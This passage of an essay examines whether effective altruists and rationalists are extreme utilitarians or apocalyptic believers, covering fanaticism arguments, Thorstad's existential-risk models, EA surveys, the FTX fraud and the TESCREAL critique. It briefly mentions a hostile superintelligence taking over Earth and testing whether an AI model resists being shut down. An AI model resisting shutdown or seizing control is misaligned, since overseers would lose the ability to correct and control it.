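Another way out is to ignore chances below some threshold, which is roughly what people do when they laugh at the mugger. But we can divide outcomes as finely as we like. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be split into millions of slightly different ten-year lives, each with a probability below the threshold, and nobody wants to ignore all of those. Beckstead and Thomas revise the rule to ignore only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Even then, if the threshold were one in a million, a chance just above it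 of creating one life would be at least as good as a chance just below it of creating 10^80 lives.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues, in a paper described in the EA Forum's *Summary*, that the case for longtermism survives even if we ignore tiny chances. This makes sense if the chance of extinction this century is a few per cent, because no reasonable threshold for ignoring chances would be that high.

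Fanatics have problems too. They would value some lottery tickets above any prize the tickets could win. One example is a lottery with a half chance of one prize, a quarter chance of a much larger one, an eighth chance of a larger one still, and so on without end. Whatever they won, they would want to trade it for another ticket. They also have to rank any chance of an infinite good above every finite one, which brings back Pascal's wager.

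Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that we should accept these consequences. In his main example, you can give $2,000 to a malaria charity that will certainly save a life, or to research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. He argues that the research is the better choice, however small the chance, though he admits that this goes against his intuition.

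His first defence is that people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a one-in-a-hundred chance of error as on one with a one-in-a-million chance. He then poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain. Would the same chance of saving some number of people be better than saving one person for certain? If they say yes, multiplying both sides by 1,000 reverses their preference, even though the choice has the same structure. If they say no, however small the certain good, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities such that an imperceptible good at the higher probability is no worse than saving any number of lives at the lower one.

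He also revives an objection from population ethics. If the value of a gamble depends on how much good the universe already contains, you may need to study ancient Egypt before deciding which charity to support.

Other philosophers have not settled the matter. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, found that the general principles behind two of these arguments conflict with fanaticism, so only restricted versions can support it. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can satisfy the intuition against fanaticism in every case. Wilkinson himself counts Bostrom, Beckstead and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who later joined Anthropic, among those who have treated fanatical conclusions as a reason to reject a theory. So several of the people who developed this reasoning thought it went wrong at the extremes but couldn't say exactly where.

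### Hoel and Crary: should anyone be adding this up?

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and novelist, thinks the reasoning goes wrong well before it involves large numbers. In his 2022 essay "Why I am not an effective altruist", he describes utilitarianism as a poison that the movement makes tolerable by diluting it. A strict utilitarian surgeon would kill a healthy stranger if the organs could save several patients. Effective altruists say they would never do this, and Hoel complains that they keep adding exceptions to avoid their theory's conclusions. He thinks good and evil differ in kind and can't be piled up and weighed like dirt.

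The best reply is that an exception can be part of someone's moral view rather than a dilution of it. A doctor may believe that killing patients is wrong and also that, among the permissible ways to spend time or money, it's better to help more people. And if an absurd consequence were enough to refute a theory, Beckstead and Thomas's result would refute every theory about risk, including whatever Hoel would replace expected value with.

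Part of his objection still holds. If effective altruists accept expected-value calculations only until the answer feels wrong, their feelings decide the hard cases. That may be wise, but it gives them less authority to tell other people to overcome their own feelings about, say, distant strangers or digital minds.

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, argues in "Against 'Effective Altruism'" (2021) that effective altruists try to look at the world from no particular standpoint, and so miss what people can see only through their own relationships and struggles. She also thinks their method favours whatever is easy to measure and leaves unjust institutions as they are. She later extended the criticism to longtermism. On this view, someone who weighs the misery of a living community against 10^16 imaginary people has already misunderstood that misery.

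People can care about extinction without taking up that standpoint. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought of humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes our particular cultures and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren. People who feel some loyalty to that project have a reason to protect it without calculating expected value. Bostrom adds that we may owe it to our ancestors to pass on what they left us, and that a religious believer might expect God to be displeased if we destroyed his masterpiece.

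Preventing extinction is also a poor example of favoring what is easy to measure, since Bostrom says that no rigorous method gives precise probabilities for the main risks. Crary's point about institutions is harder to answer, because even if preventing extinction is worth a great deal, it doesn't follow that a few rich donors should decide how much it is worth.

### Thorstad: the future may be short

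David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is in some ways a more dangerous critic because he accepts most of the premises. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, allows his opponents to use expected value and to count future lives in full. He then asks what happens to the sum if existential risk is as high as they believe. (Toby Ord has put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.)

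In his simplest model, each century is equally valuable and equally dangerous. If the risk is 20% per century and humanity gets through this one, it can expect five centuries' worth of value, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, therefore gains 2% of five centuries' worth, which is a tenth of a century's worth. If the risk is only 2% per century, survivors can expect fifty centuries' worth, but cutting the risk by a tenth removes only 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is again a tenth of a century's worth.

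The gain is the same in both cases, and it could never exceed one century's worth even if someone removed this century's risk entirely, because people who survive this century still have to survive all the later ones. Thorstad also tries versions in which each century is better than the last. Those raise the value of preventing extinction, but much less for someone who thinks the risk is high.

To reach astronomical numbers again, a pessimist has to believe the danger is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. In the table, the risk is 20% per century until the dangerous period ends. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of human life at their present value.

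| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% daily chance of death, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should spend heavily on safety. The second is almost certain to die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

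He doubts that humanity is in the position of the first person. Some people hope that we will grow wiser and cooperate more, but even a single world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as India or China, each of which has over 15% of the world's population. That increase is far too small to provide the incentive the argument needs. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only about one in ten thousand. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

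Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that correcting three common errors brings the value of preventing extinction well below the leading estimates. One error concerns risk that accumulates over time, and it affects Bostrom's example, in which 10^16 lives are spread over ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century has to be below two in a million, about 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. Cutting the risk over the whole period by even "one millionth of one percentage point" would therefore be an extraordinary achievement.

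The best reply to Thorstad concerns AI, which he says he leaves aside for lack of space. Many people who fear AI also think that a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from most other dangers. If they are right, the dangerous period might last decades, and the bottom-left cell of the table would apply. Even a 10% chance that this cell is correct, ignoring every other possibility, gives an expected value of 16 centuries. Thorstad could fairly answer that the whole case then depends on one optimistic story about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

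But even Thorstad's lowest figure, ten years of life for everyone on Earth, is enormous by ordinary standards, and he accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for people alive today.

### Counting only people now alive

About 8 billion people are alive today. If we count only them, a policy that made a catastrophe that would kill them all 0.1 percentage points less likely would save 8 million lives in expectation.

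At GiveWell's average of roughly $7,600 a life, saving 8 million people through its recommended charities would cost about $61 billion. A programme that reliably cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points for less than that would therefore save more lives per dollar, in expectation, than some of the best charities in the world, even without counting future generations. Children saved from malaria have more years ahead of them than the average person, so a careful comparison would lower the $61 billion threshold somewhat. The main difficulty is that nobody knows what it would cost to reliably cut the risk from AI by 0.1 points, and a badly designed programme could raise it.

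Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" (2023) that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use for road safety or pollution would justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes, even counting only a country's present citizens. For example, cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 340,000 American lives. American agencies commonly value a life at around $10 million, so the cut would be worth about $3.4 trillion to the United States. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to ask governments only for what this method supports, partly because voters would not accept heavy sacrifices for people in the distant future.

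This reasoning applies only if the risk is large enough to reduce by 0.1 percentage points. A P(doom) of 10% means 800 million expected deaths, and someone who holds that estimate is no more relying on a tiny probability than someone who refuses to play Russian roulette. According to the EA Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, people misapply the term to any case with high stakes, whatever the probability. By contrast, eliminating a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction would save eight expected lives, which GiveWell's charities could match for about $61,000.

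A critic can object that a high chance of disaster doesn't give any one person a high chance of preventing it. A researcher might devote a career to AI safety and have only a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of preventing disaster. That is true, but the entry on *Pascal's mugging* compares such work with voting. One vote almost never decides an election, yet we don't regard voters as victims of Pascal's mugging, because together they do decide it. The comparison holds only if safety researchers as a group have a fair chance of lowering the risk, and the critic is right if they have almost none.

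### Which conclusions need the future

Leaving out future generations greatly changes some conclusions. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. The first war would kill 7.92 billion people now alive, and the second would kill 80 million more. If only those people count, the first war accounts for nearly all the loss. Parfit thought killing the last 1% made a far greater difference than killing the first 99%, because no future generations could then exist.

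Whether we count future people affects policy. A bunker that kept 10,000 people alive through a catastrophe would be a minor project if we count only people alive today, but possibly the best investment in history if we count future people too. Bostrom's claim that the smallest cut in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives also depends on counting them. On these questions, the charge that effective altruists take utilitarian calculations to extremes has some merit, at least against those who accept the results.

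Concern for one's own children is enough to justify safety tests for new AI models, research on controlling them and plans for an emergency, if the risk of extinction is several per cent and these measures would lower it. A duty not to gamble with other people's lives without asking them would also be enough, and that is not a utilitarian reason.

Slowing down AI is the most awkward case, as Bostrom saw in 2003. He considered a utilitarian who counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. If none of those people could live to see the settlement of space, he thought, preventing extinction would be very important, like reducing world poverty or disease, but would not override everything else. If advanced technology might arrive in time to extend their lives enormously, this utilitarian would have a reason to want it quickly as well as safely, because people die while they wait.

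About 60 million people die each year. On the most generous assumption, advanced AI would end death as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then mean 60 million deaths among people now alive, and would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by 7.5 points, three quarters of the total risk for someone whose P(doom) is 10%. People who expect less from AI can accept much longer delays, because they think it would prevent fewer deaths. But anyone who expects AI either to kill everyone or to cure nearly everything probably can't justify a fifty-year delay without counting people who haven't been born.

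## Are they utilitarians in belief and in conduct?

Surveys are a better guide to what ordinary rationalists and effective altruists believe than Bostrom's calculation about 10^16 future lives, which is evidence of what Bostrom himself thinks. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 63.9% of the 532 people who answered the question leaned toward consequentialism. Another 16.2% leaned toward virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do, and 5.5% toward deontology, which starts from duties that hold whatever the results. The figures in *2022 Survey Results*, from the previous census, are almost the same.

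Professional philosophers are much more divided. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, no theory has a majority. Philosophers could endorse several theories, but LessWrong respondents could choose only one, so the fairest comparison is with philosophers who chose only one.

| | LessWrong, 2022 | LessWrong, 2023 | Philosophers, 2020, one answer only | Philosophers, 2020, all answers |
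|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 61.7% | 63.9% | 21.4% | 30.6% |
| Virtue ethics | 14.4% | 16.2% | 25.0% | 37.0% |
| Deontology | 5.6% | 5.5% | 19.7% | 32.1% |

Rationalists therefore choose consequentialism about three times as often as philosophers do, and effective altruists choose it even more often. In the 2019 EA Survey, Rethink Charity found that 80.7% of respondents identified with consequentialism, especially its utilitarian form. That figure is seven years old, and respondents had to pick from four fixed options. When a reader asked what the terms meant, the survey team replied that it couldn't say how respondents had understood them. Even so, critics are plainly right that the movement attracts people with utilitarian sympathies.

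People can lean toward consequentialism without being utilitarians, as philosophers' answers to the PhilPapers survey show. One question described a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Only 22% of philosophers thought one ought to push him, though almost 31% accepted or leaned toward consequentialism. Even if everyone who favored pushing him was a consequentialist, more than a quarter of the consequentialists did not favor it.

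They could have several reasons. Some may count a killing as a bad result in itself, apart from the loss of a life. Others may think that people who automatically refuse to kill do more good over a lifetime than people who calculate each time. And someone who only leans toward a theory may not be confident enough in it to kill a man because of it.

### Concern for everyone and willingness to harm

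Psychologists used to measure utilitarian thinking mainly with dilemmas like the footbridge, in which the "utilitarian" answer is to kill somebody. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, objected that this leaves out the generous half of the theory. They designed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure two attitudes:

- **Impartial beneficence** is equal concern for everyone's well-being, near or far. One statement is that it's wrong to keep money you don't really need if you could give it to causes that help people effectively.
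- **Instrumental harm** is willingness to hurt some people for the greater good. One statement is that you may torture an innocent person if that is the only way to stop a bomb from killing hundreds.

Respondents to the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale (OUS) rate nine statements from 1 to 7. *OUS English Original* instructs researchers to average the ratings for the five statements on beneficence and the four on harm separately. On a blog run by Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, the scale's designers advise researchers to use these two scores rather than the total, because ordinary people may hold one part of utilitarianism without the other.

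In the general public, acceptance of instrumental harm and impartial beneficence are largely independent. Kahane and colleagues found that people who accept instrumental harm tend to have more psychopathic traits, while people who score high on impartial beneficence tend to be more religious. So religious believers often share the half of utilitarianism that effective altruists promote.

*Mapping the Moral Architecture of Effective and Extraordinary Altruism* applies the scale to 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger, and 176 members of the public with similar demographics. Effective altruists and organ donors scored higher than the public on impartial beneficence, but effective altruists accepted instrumental harm more readily than either other group. Effective altruists also cared less about returning favours and deferring to authority. Among participants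 generally, those with stronger family loyalty tended to have a weaker altruistic outlook.

This is the best psychological evidence for the charge. The organ donors strengthen it, because they show that people can be extraordinarily caring toward strangers without becoming more willing to sacrifice other people. In *Measuring Impartial Beneficence*, Mihailov (2021) argues that a follower of Kant, who believes in strict duties, could also agree with the statements about beneficence. If he is right, only the statements about harm distinguish utilitarians, and those are the ones on which effective altruists stand out from other altruists.

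Effective altruists can, however, score higher than the public and still disagree with the statements. Someone who answers "slightly disagree" about torture scores higher than someone who answers "strongly disagree", but still opposes torture. People also face no consequences for their answers about imaginary bombs, so the result is better evidence of how effective altruists argue than of how they would behave.

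### How they would divide the money

Critics who accuse effective altruists of extreme utilitarianism are often objecting to longtermism, but effective altruists are less united behind it than either they or their critics suppose. In 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 250 people who worked at least five hours a week on one of the movement's causes. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that only about 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, though respondents expected more than 40% of other effective altruists to agree. They also predicted that others would rank AI among the most promising causes, but they themselves preferred global health and animal welfare.

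One commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* objected that highly engaged members do favour longtermist causes and only the less engaged are lukewarm. AE Studio replied that nearly everyone in its sample was highly engaged. That is a reasonable answer, but the company had also sent technical AI safety researchers to a separate survey. Excluding the people who worry most about AI would make the remaining sample look less worried than the whole group.

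In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss (2025) asked respondents how the movement should divide its resources. On average, respondents gave 36.6% to people alive now or soon, 35.0% to longtermist causes and 24.3% to animals in the near term, as Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize*. A few wanted to give everything to a single kind of cause. A utilitarian might do the same if she were certain of her estimates and thought the best cause could absorb all the money. Most people aren't that certain, and dividing the money can also be good utilitarian practice, because the first million dollars spent on a neglected problem usually does more good than the hundredth.

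Pedersen and Moss also asked whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. The average answer was neutral because many people agreed and many others disagreed. Those who agreed tended to give AI a higher priority. So although someone can fear AI purely for the sake of people alive today, critics are right that the effective altruists who worry most about AI are often longtermists as well.

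Members and leaders may differ too. The *EA Survey* on cause prioritization reports that, in the previous round, members wanted to give larger shares to global health and farm animals than the movement's leaders had favoured in 2019. AE Studio noticed that actual funding matched its respondents' predictions about one another better than it matched their own views. A critic who judges the movement by its grants will therefore overestimate how longtermist its members are, but may be roughly right about the grantmakers.

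### The rules they set themselves

William MacAskill has long denied that effective altruism is utilitarianism. In "The Definition of Effective Altruism" (2019), he describes it as a project that people can join without accepting any theory of what they owe others. A strict utilitarian must keep giving until another gift would hurt her as much as it helped others. An effective altruist need not accept that demand. She can give a tenth of her income, keep her promises, and still want her donations to do as much good as possible.

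The definition is accurate, and it explains how a Catholic can be an effective altruist. It is a weaker answer to critics worried about the four in five members who called themselves consequentialists, because any limit on how those members pursue good outcomes has to come from somewhere else.

Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, notes that effective altruists recognize limits such as "do no harm". He also sets out the objection that a narrow utilitarianism encourages them to pursue good ends by harmful or corrupt means. Yudkowsky tried to address this problem long before effective altruism had a name.

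His essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)" (2008) has a consequentialist argument for not acting like a consequentialist:

1. Our ancestors who gained power tended to have more children.
2. The ones who sincerely believed they were seizing power for the good of the tribe were probably better at it.
3. So when a human being concludes that cheating or killing would serve the greater good, the conclusion itself is suspicious, because evolution would produce that feeling whether or not it was true.
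4. Someone who knows this about himself should refuse, even when he can't find the flaw in his reasoning.

Yudkowsky applies this to the trolley problem. He won't agree to kill one person to save five, because the puzzle requires him to be certain of things that no human in that position could be certain of. He does say that killing the one would be right for an AI with no tendency to be corrupted by power. So the parenthesis in his title is a real restriction, and he thinks the ends can justify the means, but not when humans are deciding.

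In "Ethical Injunctions", from the same month, he turned this into a rule that you should not do some things even when you have worked out that they are right. If you conclude that you ought to murder an innocent person, you have probably made a mistake.

This safeguard is better than it may look, because people only have to notice what a clever friend is recommending and don't have to out-argue him. But it is still a claim about probabilities, and someone who thinks he is unusually good at avoiding mistakes may decide that it doesn't apply to him. A deontologist who thinks murder is wrong in itself can't make that exception, though many people in history have found other ways to justify murder.

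Yudkowsky's own politics are a small test of the rule. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that governments should ban large AI training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He accepted that some people might die to protect many more. But he wanted states to enforce a treaty, not readers to take up arms, and nearly everyone who supports having armies accepts some version of that trade-off.

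Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, went further than Yudkowsky by blaming the aim itself as well as the people pursuing it. In his September 2022 essay "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous," he wrote that effective altruists are trying to maximize something they can't define or measure and don't agree on. People who maximize one thing and are slightly wrong about what it is may sacrifice everything else that matters. He thought most effective altruists avoided this because they were reasonable people with mixed values, who maximized less in practice than their writing suggested.

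Two months later the movement's largest new donor was bankrupt.

### Double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried had substantial ties to effective altruism. As a student he met MacAskill, who suggested that he could do more good by earning a great deal and giving it away than by working for a charity. He went into finance, then founded the trading firm Alameda Research and the exchange FTX, which he promoted to effective altruists as places to work. According to Carmichael, Bankman-Fried's fortune peaked at more than $25 billion, most of which he had promised to give away.

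In March 2022 Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Cowen also asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said yes, on the assumption that the new Earths wouldn't interact with ours, so that two Earths really were worth twice as much as one.

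Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2% (0.51 × 2 = 1.02) but cuts the chance that anything survives by almost half.

| Rounds | Earths if every round is won | Chance that anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | about 6 in 10^30 | 7.2 |

After ten rounds, the expected value has risen by 22%, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about one in 840. As long as any Earths are left, playing another round has a higher expected value than stopping, but someone who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually. Cowen suggested that Bankman-Fried would gamble himself into nonexistence this way. Bankman-Fried answered that he might also gamble himself into an enormously valuable existence.

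This is the fanaticism that philosophers worry about. One of those philosophers, Nick Beckstead, wrote the story of the devil and the tickets with Teruji Thomas. He also ran the FTX Future Fund, which gave away Bankman-Fried's money.

Bankman-Fried had thought about money in a similar way. The Kelly criterion is a standard rule gamblers use to size their bets so that their money grows as fast as possible over many bets. For an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 2% of what you have. In December 2020 Bankman-Fried discussed a long shot with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 to 1. He wrote that for someone with $100,000, the Kelly stake would be about $10,000, but he would bet more like $50,000.

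His reasoning had some merit. A second billion dollars does very little for someone who spends it on yachts, so he has good reason to protect the first. A donor who buys mosquito nets can save nearly as many lives with the second billion as with the first, at least until the cheapest ways to save lives are fully funded. Donors can therefore reasonably take more risk than other rich people. But this argument works best for a small donor among many, because the others can make up for his losses. It is weaker when a movement depends on one man's fortune, because losing that fortune would ruin the movement too.

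Most effective altruists don't share his appetite for risk. On average, respondents to the 2024 EA Survey neither agreed nor disagreed with a statement about being "roughly risk-neutral", which mentioned only the risk of having no impact, not of destroying anything. AE Studio found that fewer than 15% of effective altruists had a strongly risk-taking temperament.

### Did the philosophy lead to the fraud?

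FTX secretly let Alameda borrow deposits that customers believed the exchange was holding. Alameda used the money to trade, repay lenders, and pay for investments, property and political donations. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy.

The strongest evidence that his philosophy mattered came from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had once been his girlfriend. She testified that he thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in utilitarianism, and that the only rule he recognized was to do whatever would produce the most good. She also testified that he would have flipped a coin that destroyed the world on tails if heads made it more than twice as good. Ellison was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence,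 but he had told Cowen nearly the same thing in public, so her account of the coin flip is hard to doubt.

He had therefore considered and rejected the kind of rule that MacAskill and Yudkowsky recommended. This partly defends the movement, since he acted against its published advice, but his reasoning relied on premises that most of its members share. If rules against stealing are only useful because they usually lead to good results, somebody will eventually think he has found an exception. Some rationalists whom the writer Ozy Brennan interviewed about harmful groups have also warned of this danger.

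It's less clear that Sam Bankman-Fried needed a philosophy to commit fraud. After FTX collapsed, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, and he wrote back that a lot of it was. He later said he had meant the things companies say to please regulators. Two other large crypto businesses, Celsius and Terraform Labs, collapsed the same year. Their founders later pleaded guilty to fraud, and neither had shown any interest in utilitarianism. Crypto had weak regulation, fast growth and easy access to other people's money, and those conditions were enough to produce fraud without a utilitarian motive.

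The fraud was also unjustified on utilitarian grounds. Suppose Bankman-Fried could secretly bet $8 billion of deposits at Cowen's odds. The expected profit is 51% of $8 billion minus 49% of $8 billion, or $160 million. But if he loses, some customers are ruined, and every charity that relied on him has to cut its programmes and explain itself. If these harms, on top of the lost deposits, are worse than losing about $330 million, the bet is bad even for someone completely indifferent to risk, and they were obviously worse than that.

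Defenders of utilitarianism often stop there, satisfied that he acted wrongly by utilitarian standards. But he had to do the calculation himself, and he stood to gain the most from getting it wrong. He needed a rule that would have worked even if he calculated badly, and he had argued himself out of having one.

Some of FTX's investments turned out very well. The bankruptcy administrators sold its stake in Anthropic, which it had bought for $500 million, for about $1.3 billion, and most customers have since got back the dollar value of their accounts as of November 2022, with interest. Sam Bankman-Fried's lawyers cited the expected repayments when they asked for a short sentence. The judge, Lewis Kaplan, answered that a thief who takes the money to Las Vegas and wins doesn't deserve a discount on his sentence. A careful utilitarian would agree, because she would judge the bet by the odds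 when he made it, not by how it turned out.

### What others knew

Effective altruists were on both sides of the FTX fraud. Ellison and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, came from the movement, took part in it and pleaded guilty. Ellison said that when she joined Alameda, she wouldn't have believed she would one day send lenders false balance sheets, but she grew more comfortable with it over time. That sounds more like the ordinary way people get used to wrongdoing than like someone applying a theory.

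But about half of Alameda's staff, many of them also effective altruists, had quit in 2018 because they distrusted how Bankman-Fried managed money and people. *Time* reported in March 2023 that some of them had warned the movement's leaders, including MacAskill, that he was dishonest and reckless. Those leaders kept accepting his money and letting him benefit from their good reputation, and MacAskill later joined the Future Fund as an adviser.

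The warnings came before the theft of deposits and were not about it. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate and announced that the investigation had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud. It published only a summary of the findings. It also returned everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, about $26.8 million, to the bankruptcy estate.

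Professional investors with their own money at stake had missed the fraud too, but they hadn't heard from the people who walked out. The movement tells people to follow the evidence, yet it made little use of unusually good evidence about its main donor's character. The charge of utilitarianism is plausible here in a less obvious form, since people who disapprove of fraud could still go easy on a man whose money could save a hundred thousand lives. In September 2022 a critic writing as Sven Rone, whom Carmichael quotes, warned that relying on very rich donors conflicted with the movement's promise to think critically, and that a scandal around Bankman-Fried would damage the whole movement.

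MacAskill wrote in November 2022 that he had once thought people were unlikely to misuse the movement's ideas to do harm, and that he had probably been wrong. He added that he had argued in print against letting good ends justify harmful means. Both statements are true, but his published arguments do little to weaken his admission, because Sam Bankman-Fried, his best-known recruit, had either not read them or not believed them.

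### What the members concluded

In December 2022, 1,312 effective altruists answered questions about the collapse as part of the movement's annual survey. Their average satisfaction with the community had fallen by about half a point, and the median from 8 to 7. More than half said the crisis had given them concerns about the community and its norms (55%) or about the organisations that run it (58%), and 31% had substantially lost trust in its public figures. Only 25% had new concerns about effective altruism's principles or philosophy, while 66% said they had none.

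People who had already left in disgust were unlikely to fill in the form, so the real damage was probably greater. The most engaged members worried less than others about the principles and more about the organisations. They may have known more about how the organisations had behaved, but they also had the most to lose by doubting the principles.

It was mostly reasonable for members to keep their principles. The fraud in the Bahamas is no evidence that mosquito nets don't work, or that a life matters less in one country than in another. It is evidence about a narrower belief, that people who judge by consequences can be trusted to know when to stop calculating, but the survey had no question about that. By 2024 members still hadn't agreed on what had gone wrong. When AE Studio asked whether the crisis reflected deeper problems with effective altruism, the answers formed an almost perfect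 bell curve centered near the middle of the scale.

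## Does their belief in AI catastrophe have the form of a religious apocalypse?

Whether rationalists are religious depends partly on what "religion" means, and scholars have never agreed on that. They have tried three main approaches:

- **Substantive definitions** go by what people believe. The Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion as belief in spiritual beings.
- **Functional definitions** go by what a set of beliefs does for people, such as giving them a purpose or binding them into a group.
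- **Cluster definitions** go by a list of typical traits, none of them essential. Ninian Smart, a Scottish scholar of religion, listed seven dimensions: ritual, experience, stories, doctrine, ethics, institutions, and sacred objects or places.

By Tylor's definition the answer is no. Most rationalists are atheists, and what they fear is a computer program that needs electricity.

The other definitions of religion are so broad that they also cover nationalism and football fandom. Nationalists have flags, anthems, martyrs and a day for mourning their dead, and Smart applied his seven dimensions to both nationalism and Marxism. Football fans sing together every week, wear their team's colours, and sometimes ask their relatives to scatter their ashes on the pitch. If rationalists are religious only in this broad sense, we learn little about their fear of AI by calling them religious.

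American judges have to decide what counts as a religion, because the Constitution treats religion differently from other beliefs. In Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture*, Isaac Barnes May of Yale Law School uses three questions that a federal judge proposed in 1979, in a case about Transcendental Meditation. The questions are whether a belief system deals with ultimate concerns, whether it is comprehensive, and whether it has outward signs such as ceremonies, holidays or clergy. May thinks effective altruism and rationalism largely pass, but admits that they have most trouble with the outward signs. As part of the evidence that they are comprehensive, May cites the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our world is a program on somebody else's computer. May writes that many effective altruists believe this but gives no figures, and it's hard to see how believing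 it would help anyone decide how to live.

May wants officials to listen to these groups as they would to Quakers on war, respectfully but aware of the beliefs behind the advice. That is sensible when a warning rests on a premise that outsiders can't examine. But warnings about AI rest partly on claims that outsiders can check, unlike a Quaker's pacifism, which doesn't depend on any fact about missiles. For example, an engineer who has never heard of effective altruism can test whether an AI model resists being shut down.

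To be informative, the comparison has to use traits that football and ordinary politics lack.

### New worlds and new bodies

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) compares early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing with popular books on robotics and AI, especially those by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, found the same three elements in both. The religious writers felt alienated from the world as it was, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected God to give people purified bodies to live in it. Moravec and Kurzweil resent having bodies that wear out, and they look forward to a world of intelligent machines, which people will enter by uploading their minds into computers. In their books, evolution replaces God as the guarantee that this will happen, because it produces ever greater intelligence. Geraci expanded the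 article into a book in 2010.

Most secular causes lack at least one of these elements. Campaigners against nuclear weapons may feel alienated and fear the end of the world, but they don't expect to gain new bodies. Communists expect a new world, but not one in which they will live forever.

But Moravec and Kurzweil are optimists. Geraci studied people who were eager for superhuman AI, and his article came out a year before LessWrong existed. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) recognises the same dream in current talk about AI, that technology will repair a broken world and free the mind from a body doomed to die. This describes a sales pitch for AI well, but it fits poorly with a prediction that AI will kill everybody.

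Geraci's work therefore applies to rationalists only to the extent that they share Kurzweil's hopes. Yudkowsky did in 2000, when he wrote that the singularity was a good thing and that people should help make it happen. Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru argue that he and the other pessimists never really gave up those hopes.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres is a philosopher who once wrote about the future alongside leading transhumanists. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The extropians were transhumanists who began to organise in the late 1980s. Cosmists hope that humans will merge with machines and spread through the universe.

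In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that some twentieth-century atheists missed the meaning and hope that religion had given people, so they invented a religion of their own. Its heaven is built by people, its resurrection is cryonics, and its God is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual work a person can. If the machine turns on its makers, it becomes a demon. In this account, people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up hope for the same paradise but disagree about how to get there.

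The historical half appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises it, and with some details from Torres's article it runs as follows:

1. Francis Galton and his followers tried to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. This first wave of eugenics faded in the 1970s.
2. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.
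3. In the 1990s, genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres call this the second wave, and count the TESCREAL movements as examples of it.
4. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the early extropian movement, then shaped the movements that came after it.
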